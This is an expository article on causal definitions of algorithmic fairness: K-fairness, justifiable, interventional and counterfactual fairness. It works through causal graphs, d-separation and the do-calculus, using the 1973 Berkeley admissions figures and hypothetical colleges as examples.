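# Graphical criteria for justifiable and path-specific fairness: when every causal path from a sensitive attribute to a decision passes through an admissible variable

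## Causal graphs, interventions and admissible variables

Justifiable fairness is a standard for judging whether an automated decision discriminates on a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race. Like other causal definitions of fairness, it considers how the attribute influences the decision, not only how the two correlate. A user names the variables through which the attribute is allowed to influence the decision, and influence by any other route counts as unfair. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard in *Capuchin*, along with a method for repairing training data, and proved that a classifier meets it if every causal path from the attribute to the decision passes through one of the named variables. Both the definition and the proof use causal graphs, which are usually explained with a set of admission figures from 1973.

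### The Berkeley admissions case

In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. The university feared lawsuits and bad publicity and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to examine the figures, according to The Spectator Australia's *Why data doesn’t always reveal the truth* (2018). (*Capuchin* repeats the common but false story that Berkeley was sued.) Bickel and two co-authors reported in 1975 that the gap largely disappeared once they compared men and women who had applied to the same department, a pattern visible in the six largest departments.

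| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains that an overall rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and that the weights can differ between the groups being compared. Here the weights are the shares of men and women who applied to each department. Departments A and B admitted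 more than 60% of their applicants, and about 51% of the men in the table applied to one of them, compared with 7% of the women. No other department in the table admitted more than 37% of either sex.

Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated, and that women tended to apply to departments where places were scarce. That conclusion treats gender's influence on admission through choice of department differently from a direct influence of gender on the committee. A causal graph represents these influences as separate paths from gender to admission.

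### The case as a graph

Salimi and colleagues use five arrows to connect the applicant's gender (S), the department (D), the applicant's hobbies (H) and the admission decision (O).

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| S → D | Men and women apply to departments at different rates |
| D → O | Each department makes its own decisions |
| S → H | Gender influences hobbies |
| H → O | The office considers extracurricular activities |
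| H → D | Some departments attract people with certain hobbies, as mathematics may attract chess players |

The hobbies are invented for this example, since the Berkeley records contain only sex, department and decision. The graph also has no arrow S → O, because in the example the office anonymises gender. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a smaller graph that omits hobbies and includes the direct arrow. That graph is more cautious for the real Berkeley case, where gender was suspected of directly influencing decisions.

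Each variable is a *node* of the graph. An arrow from one node to another means that the first node is a direct cause, or *parent*, of the second. A *directed path* is a sequence of arrows followed forward from node to node, and the *descendants* of X are the nodes that can be reached from X along directed paths. Three directed paths lead from S to O: S → D → O, S → H → O and S → H → D → O. The graph is a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG) because no directed path returns to its starting point.

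A *causal* DAG carries a further assumption. The value of every variable is a function of its parents and of some outside factors that do not appear in the graph, and the outside factors of different variables are independent of one another. It follows that the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents:

$$P(s,h,d,o) = P(s)\,P(h \mid s)\,P(d \mid s,h)\,P(o \mid h,d)$$

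The last factor does not contain s, so once we know an applicant's hobbies and department, gender provides no further information about the decision.

Data alone rarely determine the arrows in a causal graph. A table of S and D fits S → D and D → S equally well, because P(s)P(d | s) and P(d)P(s | d) are both equal to P(s, d). The direction comes from knowledge of the world, in this case that an applicant has a gender long before choosing a department. Kilbertus and colleagues note more generally that models with different causal structures can usually produce the same joint distribution.

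### Seeing and setting

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets X to x regardless of its causes. In the graph, it removes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows unchanged. In the factorisation, it removes the factor for X and replaces X with x in the remaining factors.

Take the computer science department, cs for short. The probability of decision o among people who applied there is

$$P(o \mid D=cs) = \frac{\sum_{s,h} P(s)\,P(h \mid s)\,P(D=cs \mid s,h)\,P(o \mid D=cs,h)}{P(D=cs)}$$

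and the probability of o if somebody assigned every applicant to computer science is

$$P(o \mid do(D=cs)) = \sum_{s,h} P(s)\,P(h \mid s)\,P(o \mid D=cs,h)$$

*Capuchin* omits the necessary division by P(D = cs) from the conditional probability. It also describes the intervention as deleting the arrow S → D, but the intervention deletes H → D as well.

P(O = 1 | D = cs) weights the admission rate for each hobby by the hobby's frequency among applicants who chose computer science, while P(O = 1 | do(D = cs)) weights it by the hobby's frequency among all applicants. Suppose half of all applicants play chess, but 80% of those who choose computer science do, and the department admits 50% of chess players and 20% of everyone else. Then P(O = 1 | D = cs) is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and P(O = 1 | do(D = cs)) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

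Comparing conditional probabilities instead of interventional ones can hide bias altogether. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire and may be biased against those whose classes started the year at a low level. The school's neighbourhood influences both the class's level and the firing decision. The system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones, so comparing these rates reveals no bias. Yet in high-income neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes, who barely affect the overall rate because only a fifth of the classes there are weak. The interventional probabilities reveal the bias, since the system would fire 13% of teachers if all of them had weak classes but about 4.4% if all had strong ones.

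The trouble in that example comes from a common cause of the sensitive attribute and the decision, known as a *confounder*. Gender in the Berkeley graph has no parents, so an intervention on it deletes nothing and P(o | do(S = s)) equals P(o | S = s). The equality fails again once the department enters:

$$P(o \mid do(S=s), do(D=d)) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\,P(o \mid h,d)$$

$$P(o \mid S=s, D=d) = \sum_h P(h \mid s,d)\,P(o \mid h,d)$$

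People of one gender who chose a given department may have different hobbies from people of that gender in general. K-fairness, the building block of justifiable fairness, compares interventional probabilities.

### Reading independence off the graph

Factorisation has consequences for which variables are independent of which, and a purely graphical test called *d-separation* finds them. For this test a path may run along arrows in either direction. *Conditioning* on a variable means looking only at cases in which it has a known value. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), a study of neural networks that infer causal graphs from data, gives the rules for three nodes at a time:

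- In a chain such as S → D → O, dependence passes from end to end until one conditions on the middle node.
- In a fork such as D ← H → O, the common cause H makes department and decision dependent, and conditioning on H removes the dependence.
- In S → D ← R, where R is the applicant's state of residence, two arrows meet at D, which makes D a *collider*. Nothing passes until one conditions on D or on one of its descendants.

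Colliders are counterintuitive because conditioning on one can make unrelated variables dependent. For example, if only men and Californians apply to a department, any woman who applies there must be a Californian, even if gender and residence are unrelated in the whole applicant pool.

A path of any length is *active* given a set Z if every collider on it is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and no other intermediate node is in Z. Otherwise it is *blocked*. Z d-separates two variables outside Z if it blocks every path between them. In the five-arrow graph, D and H together d-separate S from O, but D alone does not, because S → H → O stays active and conditioning on D also activates S → D ← H → O.

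The statistician William Kruskal used the same observation against the original Berkeley analysis. If state of residence influences both the choice of department and the decision, a comparison within departments activates the path S → D ← R → O. The admission rates of men and women may then differ, or agree, for reasons unrelated to any direct influence of gender. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the six largest departments while allowing for a hidden common cause of this kind. A graph without the arrow S → O implies certain inequalities between the observed frequencies, and none of a million draws from their posterior distribution violated them. The data are therefore compatible with a committee that ignored gender, but also with one that did not, and Bhadane and colleagues call the question undecidable from these records.

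A distribution and a DAG are *Markov compatible* if every d-separation in the graph corresponds to a conditional independence in the distribution. In the chain S → D → O, for example, S and O must be independent given D. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) reviews a theorem that a distribution is Markov compatible with a DAG if and only if it factorises over the DAG. Independent outside factors guarantee Markov compatibility, so a causal DAG as defined above is Markov compatible with its distribution.

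*Faithfulness* is the converse, an extra assumption that every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. Bhadane and colleagues give a three-node case in which it fails. Gender S influences department D, both influence the decision O, and all three take the values 0 and 1. The committee tosses a fair coin and admits the applicant exactly when an odd number of S, D and the coin equal 1. Within each department it admits half the men and half the women, so O is independent of S given D. The graph still has an arrow S → O, because changing an applicant's gender while holding the department and coin fixed flips the decision.

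Under Markov compatibility, a dependence between S and O given D rules out every graph in which D d-separates S from O, whereas conditional independence rules out no graph unless one also assumes faithfulness.

### Labels, outputs and inputs

People made the Berkeley admission decisions. If the university now trained a classifier on the old records, the graph would need two nodes for admission. The *label* Y is the recorded decision, and the *output* O is what the classifier predicts or decides for an applicant. Unlike Y, which may depend on things that no database holds, such as a professor's impression of a letter, O depends only on the classifier's *inputs* X. Kilbertus and colleagues accordingly model a predictor as a node without children whose parents are its inputs, and the same convention applies to O from here on.

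Whoever builds the classifier chooses the arrows into O, and so knows them without relying on a theory of the world. The graph's other arrows, among S, D and H, remain assumptions about applicants and society.

Withholding gender from the classifier removes only the arrow S → O. Gender can still affect the decision along the path S → H → O, because a hobby such as captaining the women's chess team carries the applicant's gender into the inputs. Salimi and colleagues describe a system that Amazon began building in 2014, which scored job applicants from one to five after training on ten years of recruiting data. By 2015 the team had found that it favoured men. Amazon edited the system to make it neutral on gender, but had no guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and abandoned the project in 2017.

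### Admissible variables

Salimi and colleagues let the user decide whether an influence along a path is acceptable, since neither the graph nor the data determines this. The user divides all variables other than S and O into an *admissible* set A, through which S may influence the output, and an *inadmissible* set I, which holds the rest. In their version of the Berkeley case, the user declares department admissible, which leaves hobbies inadmissible. Others dispute that choice of department should count as admissible.

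Two of the three directed paths from S to O, S → D → O and S → H → D → O, pass through the admissible variable D, the department. The third, S → H → O, does not, so the five-arrow graph fails the condition of the path theorem. If the office stopped considering hobbies, the arrow H → O would be deleted and the graph would satisfy the condition. The arrow H → D could stay, since any influence it carries reaches O only through D.

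### Two statistical measures for comparison

Older definitions of fairness use conditional probabilities and no interventions. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive decisions in the two groups. With S = 1 for the protected group and S = 0 for the privileged one,

$$P(O=1 \mid S=1) = P(O=1 \mid S=0)$$

*Conditional statistical parity* requires the same among people who share the values of the admissible variables, for every combination of values a:

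$$P(O=1 \mid S=1, A=a) = P(O=1 \mid S=0, A=a)$$

For a binary attribute S and decision O, demographic parity means that O is independent of S, and conditional parity means that O is independent of S given the admissible variables A. In Berkeley's 1973 admissions, men's and women's admission rates differed by almost ten percentage points, so the decisions did not satisfy demographic parity. With department as the only admissible variable, they came close to conditional parity in most of the large departments, but not in department A, where women's admission rate was twenty points higher than men's.

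Anyone with the table of applicants can compute both measures without a graph. However, conditioning on A can activate a path through a collider. For example, if state of residence influences both department and decision, conditional parity can fail even though gender affects admission only through the department.

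## How justifiable fairness is defined

Justifiable fairness compares what would happen if someone intervened to set both gender and the admissible variables, whereas conditional parity compares men and women who happen to share the same admissible values. Salimi and colleagues build the definition in three steps. K-fairness is a condition on a single set of variables K. Interventional fairness requires K-fairness for every K, and justifiable fairness requires it only for the sets that contain all the admissible variables.

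### K-fairness

Let K be any set of variables in the graph other than S and O. A classifier is *K-fair* if

$$P(O=o \mid do(S=0), do(K=k)) = P(O=o \mid do(S=1), do(K=k))$$

for every output o and every combination of values k. To check this, one fixes the variables in K, switches S for the whole population and compares the two distributions of O. Variables outside K keep their usual causes, so those that descend from S may change along with it. If S has more than two values, as race usually does, the equation must hold for every pair of them.

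Whether a process is K-fair can depend on the choice of K. In the earlier chess example, computer science admits 50% of chess players and 20% of everyone else. Suppose that 70% of men and 30% of women play. If all applicants were assigned to computer science, the admission rate would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41 with gender set to male and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29 with gender set to female. The process is therefore not {D}-fair, but it is {D, H}-fair because gender cannot influence the decision once department and hobby are both fixed.

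### Why comparing the two groups overall is not enough

The simplest choice is the empty set, which means comparing only do(S = 0) with do(S = 1). Salimi and colleagues describe a college where this comparison fails to reveal blatant discrimination. Department 1 admits only qualified men, and department 2 admits only qualified women. The only arrows in the causal graph run from gender (S), department (D) and qualification (Q) to the decision (O). Half of the applicants choose each department, and half of each department's applicants are qualified.

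A man gets in if he is qualified and has applied to department 1, and a woman if she is qualified and has applied to department 2. Hence

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=0)) = P(O=1 \mid do(S=1)) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

(*Capuchin* gives 1/2 for both, which leaves out one of the coins.) Now fix the department:

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=0), do(D=1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(O=1 \mid do(S=1), do(D=1)) = 0$$

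In department 2 the figures are reversed. The college is ∅-fair (K-fair for the empty set) but not {D}-fair. Each department discriminates as much as it can, and the overall rates are equal only because the two biases cancel out.

The example is an objection to *proxy fairness*, a condition that Kilbertus and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. It requires the output to have the same distribution whatever values an intervention gives to the *proxies* of the sensitive attribute. Proxies are variables that stand in for the attribute, as a first name does for gender, and they may include the attribute itself. Department is not a proxy in this college because men and women choose each department equally often, so proxy fairness does not require checking each department separately.

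### Interventional fairness

Salimi and colleagues call a classifier *interventionally fair* if it is K-fair for every set K. There are four such sets in the two-department college example. The college is K-fair when K is ∅ or {Q} but not when K is {D} or {D, Q}, so it is interventionally unfair.

They argue that this is the strongest notion of fairness that one can test on data and that still correctly captures discrimination between groups. The test needs a causal graph as well as data, because different graphs can fit the same data. Interventional and justifiable fairness both need the graph's arrows, or some assumption that replaces them, but neither needs the functions that turn causes into effects. Makhlouf and colleagues write that the two definitions do not require the underlying causal model, which is right only if "model" means those functions.

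Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, call interventional fairness too restrictive in practice and use Berkeley admissions as their example. Intervening on gender reproduces the observed admission rates, which were much higher for men than for women, so ∅-fairness fails. It would fail even if every department ignored both gender and hobbies, as long as men and women applied at different rates to departments with different admission rates.

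### Justifiable fairness

The remedy is to let the user declare some variables admissible. With A as the admissible set, a classifier is *justifiably fair* if it is K-fair for every K that contains all of A:

$$A \subseteq K \subseteq V \setminus \{S, O\}$$

where V is the set of all variables in the graph. Fixing the admissible variables stops S from influencing the output through them, so any difference that remains must have come by another route. Sets that leave out part of A do not count, because a difference found with such a set might be influence that the user has allowed.

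If no variable is admissible, A is the empty set. Every set contains the empty set, so justifiable fairness becomes interventional fairness. If the user declares every variable admissible, K = A is the one set left to check, and the definition rules out only a direct influence of S on O. Each variable that the user moves into A halves the number of sets to check, and a classifier that was already justifiably fair remains so. The user can therefore make any classifier that does not use S as an input qualify by declaring enough variables admissible.

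A classifier may use an inadmissible variable in some cases, because the inadmissible set also includes variables that S does not influence. For example, if gender has no effect on an applicant's state of residence, a classifier may use the state freely, since switching gender does not change it. Later papers sometimes put such variables in a separate category. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) lists them as "additional" attributes and otherwise keeps the original definition.

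### Why the definition covers every larger set

Requiring K-fairness for A alone, called *A-fairness* here, can miss discrimination even though fixing the admissible variables closes the permitted routes. In the two-department college, suppose the user declares qualification admissible, which seems uncontroversial, and leaves department inadmissible. With everyone qualified, the college admits the men who applied to department 1 and the women who applied to department 2, which is half of the men and half of the women. With nobody qualified, it admits no one. The college is therefore {Q}-fair, and so A-fair, even though each department admits applicants of only one sex.

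The other set that contains A is {Q, D}. Among qualified applicants to department 1, the admission rate is 1 for men and 0 for women, so the college is neither {Q, D}-fair nor justifiably fair. Gender determines whether each qualified applicant is admitted, but A-fairness does not capture this because it averages over the departments.

Checking only the largest set, in which every variable is fixed, is also not enough. In the chess example, with department admissible, the sets to check are {D} and {D, H}. The process is K-fair for {D, H} but not for {D}, because gender can still act through the hobby when only department is fixed. K-fairness for one set does not generally imply K-fairness for a larger or smaller one, so the definition has to require it for every set.

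Justifiable fairness is laborious to check directly. With 20 inadmissible variables there are 2²⁰ sets, just over a million, and each requires a comparison at every combination of values. The path theorem replaces these comparisons with an inspection of the graph.

### Groups and individuals

K-fairness compares probabilities across a population, and these can be equal even when gender affects the decision for individual applicants. Salimi and colleagues give the example of a college that tosses a fair, unrecorded coin for each applicant, admitting women on heads and men on tails. The coin is an outside factor, so the graph has only two nodes, S and O, with an arrow between them.

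The only available K is the empty set, and the admission rate is 1/2 under both do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), so the college is interventionally fair and therefore justifiably fair. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different.

If the coin were recorded as a variable C with its own node, {C}-fairness would fail, because the college admits all women and no men on heads. The same admissions process can therefore count as fair or unfair depending on which variables the graph contains. Assuming faithfulness would exclude this example, because S and O are independent even though an arrow connects them.

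An experiment on gender alone could not reveal the hidden coin either. A second college could ignore gender and admit everyone whose coin lands heads. Both colleges would then admit half the men and half the women, whether an experimenter sets gender or only observes it. Salimi and colleagues settle for a definition based on groups because data generally cannot show what would have happened to a particular individual.

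### Counterfactual fairness

A definition that does aim at individuals is *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced. Let U stand for the outside factors and let X, for the moment, stand for all of a person's recorded variables other than S and O. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every s and s′, and every output o,

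$$P(O_{S \leftarrow s}(U)=o \mid X=x, S=s) = P(O_{S \leftarrow s'}(U)=o \mid X=x, S=s)$$

The subscript S ← s′ means that an intervention has set S to s′. To calculate the output under this intervention, one infers from the person's actual record which outside factors are likely, changes S, and then recalculates everything that depends on S, including the output, while keeping the outside factors fixed. Both sides of the equation condition on the same actual record, whereas K-fairness conditions on no record.

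Salimi and colleagues claim that counterfactual fairness also fails to detect the hidden coin, and they are right for this definition. The record contains only the applicant's gender, which carries no information about the coin, so both sides of the equation equal 1/2.

They also claim that a stricter version misses it, and report that the authors of *Counterfactual Fairness* confirmed this. The stricter version, which Kusner and colleagues print in their supplement, requires the two outputs to be identical and not just equally distributed:

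$$P(O_{S \leftarrow s}(U) = O_{S \leftarrow s'}(U) \mid X=x, S=s) = 1$$

With the hidden coin the two outputs always differ, so the probability that they match is 0 and the college violates the condition. The claim is wrong for the stricter version as printed. Kusner and colleagues still prefer their original definition, partly because they are unsure whether adding independent noise to a prediction is unfair.

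Counterfactual fairness, as originally defined, does rule out some unfairness to individuals that interventional fairness allows. Suppose each applicant's hobby depends on a fair coin flip, so that a woman plays chess if the coin lands heads and a man plays if it lands tails. The college admits exactly the chess players. Half of each gender play, so the college is ∅-fair, and it is {H}-fair because admission depends only on the hobby. It is therefore interventionally fair on the graph S → H → O. But if a woman plays chess, her coin must have landed heads, so as a man she would not have played or been admitted, which violates counterfactual fairness.

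Recording this coin in the graph would again expose it, provided that K may include the coin. In Zheng and colleagues' version of the definition, K can include only the classifier's inputs. A classifier that takes the hobby but not the coin as input would therefore satisfy their version but fail the original. However, they also assume faithfulness, which rules out such coins.

If the effects of S along different paths cancel out, a predictor can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still fail K-fairness for some K, so counterfactual fairness is not simply the stronger standard.

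### One name, several conditions

Later papers use the name "interventional fairness" for conditions much weaker than the original. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) defines it as A-fairness and credits the definition to Salimi and colleagues. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Chikahara builds on, does the same. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) calls the same condition "causal fairness" and presents it as an extension of Salimi and colleagues' interventional fairness to classifiers. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "interventional fairness" for ∅-fairness, which it attributes to Kilbertus and colleagues, and mentions A-fairness in a footnote.

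The last column of the table gives the results for the two-department college with qualification as the only admissible variable.

| Condition | K-fair for | Name in the literature | Two-department college |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅-fairness | the empty set only | "Interventional fairness" in Li and colleagues | Satisfied |
| A-fairness | A only | "Interventional fairness" in Zuo and colleagues and Chikahara; "causal fairness" in Galhotra and colleagues | Satisfied |
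| Justifiable fairness | every set that contains A | The same in Salimi and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues | Violated |
| Interventional fairness | every set | The same in Salimi and colleagues | Violated |

Interventional fairness in the original sense implies justifiable fairness for any choice of A, and justifiable fairness implies A-fairness. Neither converse holds. A-fairness is weaker than the original interventional fairness in two ways. It allows influence through the admissible variables, as intended, but it also allows opposite biases that average out across the inadmissible ones. Justifiable fairness allows only the first. The definitions of A-fairness and justifiable fairness coincide only when there are no inadmissible variables.

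Zuo and colleagues train a predictor with a penalty for violating A-fairness, but even a penalty of zero would not show that the predictor is justifiably fair. Chikahara leaves the admissible set empty in the main experiments, which reduces A-fairness to ∅-fairness, a measure by which the two-department college would show no unfairness.

*A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* describes another condition, "intervention fairness", which compares do(S = s) with do(S = s′) among people who are then *observed* to have the same record x. An example from Kusner and colleagues shows how different this condition is. Suppose an exam score is X = S + U, where U is talent and members of group 1 get an extra point from better coaching. Among people with equal scores, those in group 1 have less talent. A predictor that measured talent directly would therefore give the two groups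 different predictions at each score, violating the condition, even though changing a person's group would never change their prediction.

Surveys can also be unreliable on these definitions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the admissible variables as a subset of the protected attributes, but they are other variables that the protected attribute may influence. Makhlouf and colleagues correctly define justifiable fairness over all sets that contain A, but they also write that intervening on the admissible variables "or any superset of them" is enough, and they check only A in their hiring example.

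## Which paths stay active after an intervention

The interventions in the definition of K-fairness delete arrows from the causal graph, and the sensitive attribute S can then affect the output O only along the remaining paths. Conditional parity deletes no arrows and can activate blocked paths, so the two methods can give different answers about whether the same college discriminates.

### The graph after the intervention

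Setting S and K deletes every arrow into S or into a variable in K. In the five-arrow Berkeley graph, no arrow points into gender, so the result depends only on K.

| K | Arrows deleted | Directed paths left from S to O |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | None | S → D → O, S → H → O, S → H → D → O |
| {D} | S → D, H → D | S → H → O |
| {H} | S → H | S → D → O |
| {D, H} | S → D, H → D, S → H | None |

Setting only department leaves one path active, S → H → O, which produced the gap between 41% and 29% in the chess example.

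An applicant assigned to computer science may have preferred another department, and this preference may depend on gender. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) uses a type of graph that represents both the assignment and the preference. It splits each variable that an intervention sets into two nodes. One node holds the value the variable would have had if it had not been set, and keeps the incoming arrows. The other holds the imposed value and keeps the outgoing arrows. The applicant's preferred department still depends on gender and hobbies, but it has no outgoing arrows because the admissions office acts only on the assigned department.

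### Four kinds of path

A directed path through K, such as S → D → O when K contains the department D, carries no influence under either conditioning or intervention. Conditioning on D compares people who applied to the same department, and setting D deletes the arrow S → D.

A directed path that does not pass through K stays active under both methods. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, give an example from hiring for manual labour, where a sensitive attribute V₁ influences the decision through an admissible attribute V₃ and through another attribute, V₂. Setting V₃ deletes the arrow V₁ → V₃, but the path from V₁ through V₂ to the decision remains, so they conclude that the classifier is not justifiably fair. This conclusion depends on their assumption of faithfulness, because without it an active path could have no net influence.

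The shortest directed path, the single arrow S → O, has no intermediate variable, so holding other variables constant cannot remove it, as Judea Pearl noted in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). If a classifier uses gender as an input, a path from gender to the output therefore stays active whatever K contains.

A *back-door path* begins with an arrow into S. In the earlier example of the fired teachers, the sensitive attribute is the class's starting level, and there is a back-door path because the school's neighbourhood influences both that level and the firing decision. Conditioning on K leaves this path active unless K includes the neighbourhood. Setting the starting level deletes the arrow into it from the neighbourhood, which removes the path whatever K contains.

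Finally, a path may pass through a collider in K, as in S → D ← Q → O, where Q is the applicant's qualification. Conditioning on department can then make gender informative about qualification, as it did for residence in the earlier example. An intervention that sets D deletes both arrows into it. Somebody other than the applicant then picks the department, so the choice carries no information about the applicant.

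| Kind of path | Example | Conditioning on S and K | Setting S and K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, through K | S → D → O, with D in K | Blocked | Removed |
| Directed, missing K | S → H → O, with H outside K | Active | Active |
| Back-door | S ← C → O, with C outside K | Active | Removed |
| Through a collider in K | S → D ← Q → O, with D in K and Q outside | Active | Removed |

Conditioning and setting have the same effect on the directed paths but different effects on the other two. When a path contains a collider outside K, setting S and K never activates the path, but conditioning does if K contains a descendant of the collider and the rest of the path is open.

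The same reasoning covers paths of any length. Salimi and colleagues note in an appendix that, when one conditions on nothing, a path between two variables is open only if one causes the other along it or both descend from a common cause on it. After the intervention, nothing in the graph causes S, so every open path from S to O is directed. No arrow points into K any more, so S can influence O only along directed paths that avoid K.

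Adding variables to K deletes more arrows, so it can never open a path. Malinsky and colleagues prove a general version of this and say that interventions "always help" with conditional independence. Conditioning on more variables, by contrast, can block or open paths, depending on whether the variables are colliders.

### Rule 3 of the do-calculus

The conclusion about directed paths is a special case of Rule 3 of the *do-calculus*, which Pearl developed in 1995 for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions. This rule allows one to add or delete an intervention on a variable without changing the probability of the outcome if, once the other interventions are in place, no directed path leads from that variable to the outcome.

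Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states the rule for the general case, in which one may also condition on observed variables. K-fairness involves no such observations, so the rule reduces to

$$P(o \mid do(K=k), do(S=s)) = P(o \mid do(K=k))$$

whenever K d-separates S from O in the graph without arrows into S or K. The right-hand side does not contain s. If the condition holds, setting gender to male and setting it to female must give the same distribution of decisions, and the process is K-fair.

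*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) explains the condition by adding a node to the graph for the act of setting S, with an arrow into S. The rule applies if this node is d-separated from the outcome. Any back-door path from the new node enters S and leaves along another arrow that points into S, so S is a collider and blocks the path. This also shows why common causes of gender and the decision do not matter once somebody sets gender.

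Malinsky and colleagues show that a simpler rule can replace rule 3 without weakening the calculus. They call the principle behind it *causal irrelevance*: an intervention on a variable can be dropped if every directed path from it to the outcome passes through another variable that has been set. The principle holds because each variable is computed from its parents and outside factors, whatever the distribution of those factors. It therefore holds even when there are hidden common causes, provided that the graph shows every directed path.

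If every directed path from the sensitive attribute to the decision passes through K, the process is K-fair. A process with active paths may still be K-fair, because influences along two active paths can cancel, as they do in the first of the two colleges below.

### College I: equal rates that hide discrimination

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe two imaginary colleges, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants, in *Interventional Fairness*, the conference version of *Capuchin*. The user declares department an admissible variable in both.

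| College and department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| College I, department B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| College I, total | 32 of 100 (32%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| College II, department A | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| College II, department B | 40 of 90 (44%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| College II, total | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

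In College I, both departments admit on the basis of hobbies, and all men have one hobby and all women another. Department A favours the men's hobby and department B the women's. Most applicants choose the department that is less likely to admit them, which is why the overall rates come out equal:

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

for men and for women alike. An intervention on gender alone reproduces these rates, so the college is ∅-fair even though paths through department and through hobby are both active. It also satisfies demographic parity and proxy fairness.

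Setting the department removes the influence of gender on the choice of department and leaves the path S → H → O. If everyone had to apply to department A, the admission rate for gender s would be

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=s), do(D=A)) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\,P(O=1 \mid h, D=A)$$

This equals 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. In department B, it equals 0.2 for men and 0.8 for women. The college is not {D}-fair, so it is not justifiably fair.

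Conditional parity also detects the discrimination, and Salimi and colleagues note that it is the only earlier measure they consider that does. Gender completely determines the hobby here, so once we know an applicant's gender, their choice of department adds no information about their hobby. The rates among people who chose a department therefore equal the rates under the intervention. If hobbies varied within each gender and also influenced the choice of department, the two rates could differ.

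Hobby and gender coincide, so we cannot tell from the records whether the departments react to the hobby or to gender itself. This does not affect the judgement on the college, because neither S → H → O nor S → O passes through department.

### College II: unequal rates without discrimination

College II admits every qualified applicant and rejects everyone else. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified. In each department, however, men have the higher admission rate, by 20 percentage points in A and 24 in B. (The text of *Interventional Fairness* gives 0.8 and 0.2 as the rates for the two genders in department A, but its own table gives 80% for women and 100% for men.)

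The differences arise because qualification influences where people apply, and does so differently for men and women.

| Applicants | Apply to A | Apply to B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 10 | 40 |
| Unqualified men | 0 | 50 |
| Qualified women | 40 | 10 |
| Unqualified women | 10 | 40 |

Few men apply to department A, but all who do are qualified, while one in five of the women who apply there is not. Gender and qualification are independent in the whole applicant pool but dependent within each department, as expected when department is a collider between them. Conditioning on department activates the path S → D ← Q → O. A comparison of men and women within the same department then picks up their difference in qualification, which looks like a difference in treatment.

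Now suppose that somebody assigns all applicants to one department. The assignment does not change anyone's qualification, so half of each gender remains qualified:

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=s), do(D=d)) = \sum_q P(q)\,P(O=1 \mid q,d) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

The rate is 50% for men and women in both departments. The conditional probability replaces P(q) with P(q | s, d), the share of qualified people among applicants of gender s who chose department d. For department A, this share is 1 for men and 0.8 for women, which reproduces the gap in the table.

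In Salimi and colleagues' graph, the only directed path from gender (S) to the admission decision (O) is S → D → O. This path passes through department (D), which is admissible, so College II is justifiably fair. Its departments apply the same standard, so the choice of department doesn't affect the decision, and therefore gender doesn't either. This means College II also satisfies interventional fairness, which allows no admissible variables. It satisfies demographic parity but fails conditional parity.

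### How conditional parity can mislead

Enforcing conditional parity at College II could introduce discrimination. Suppose the college orders both departments to bring the men's admission rate down to the women's. Department A could reject two of its ten qualified men, lowering their rate from 100% to 80%. Department B would have to reject 22 of its 40 qualified men, so that it admitted 18 of 90 men, or 20%.

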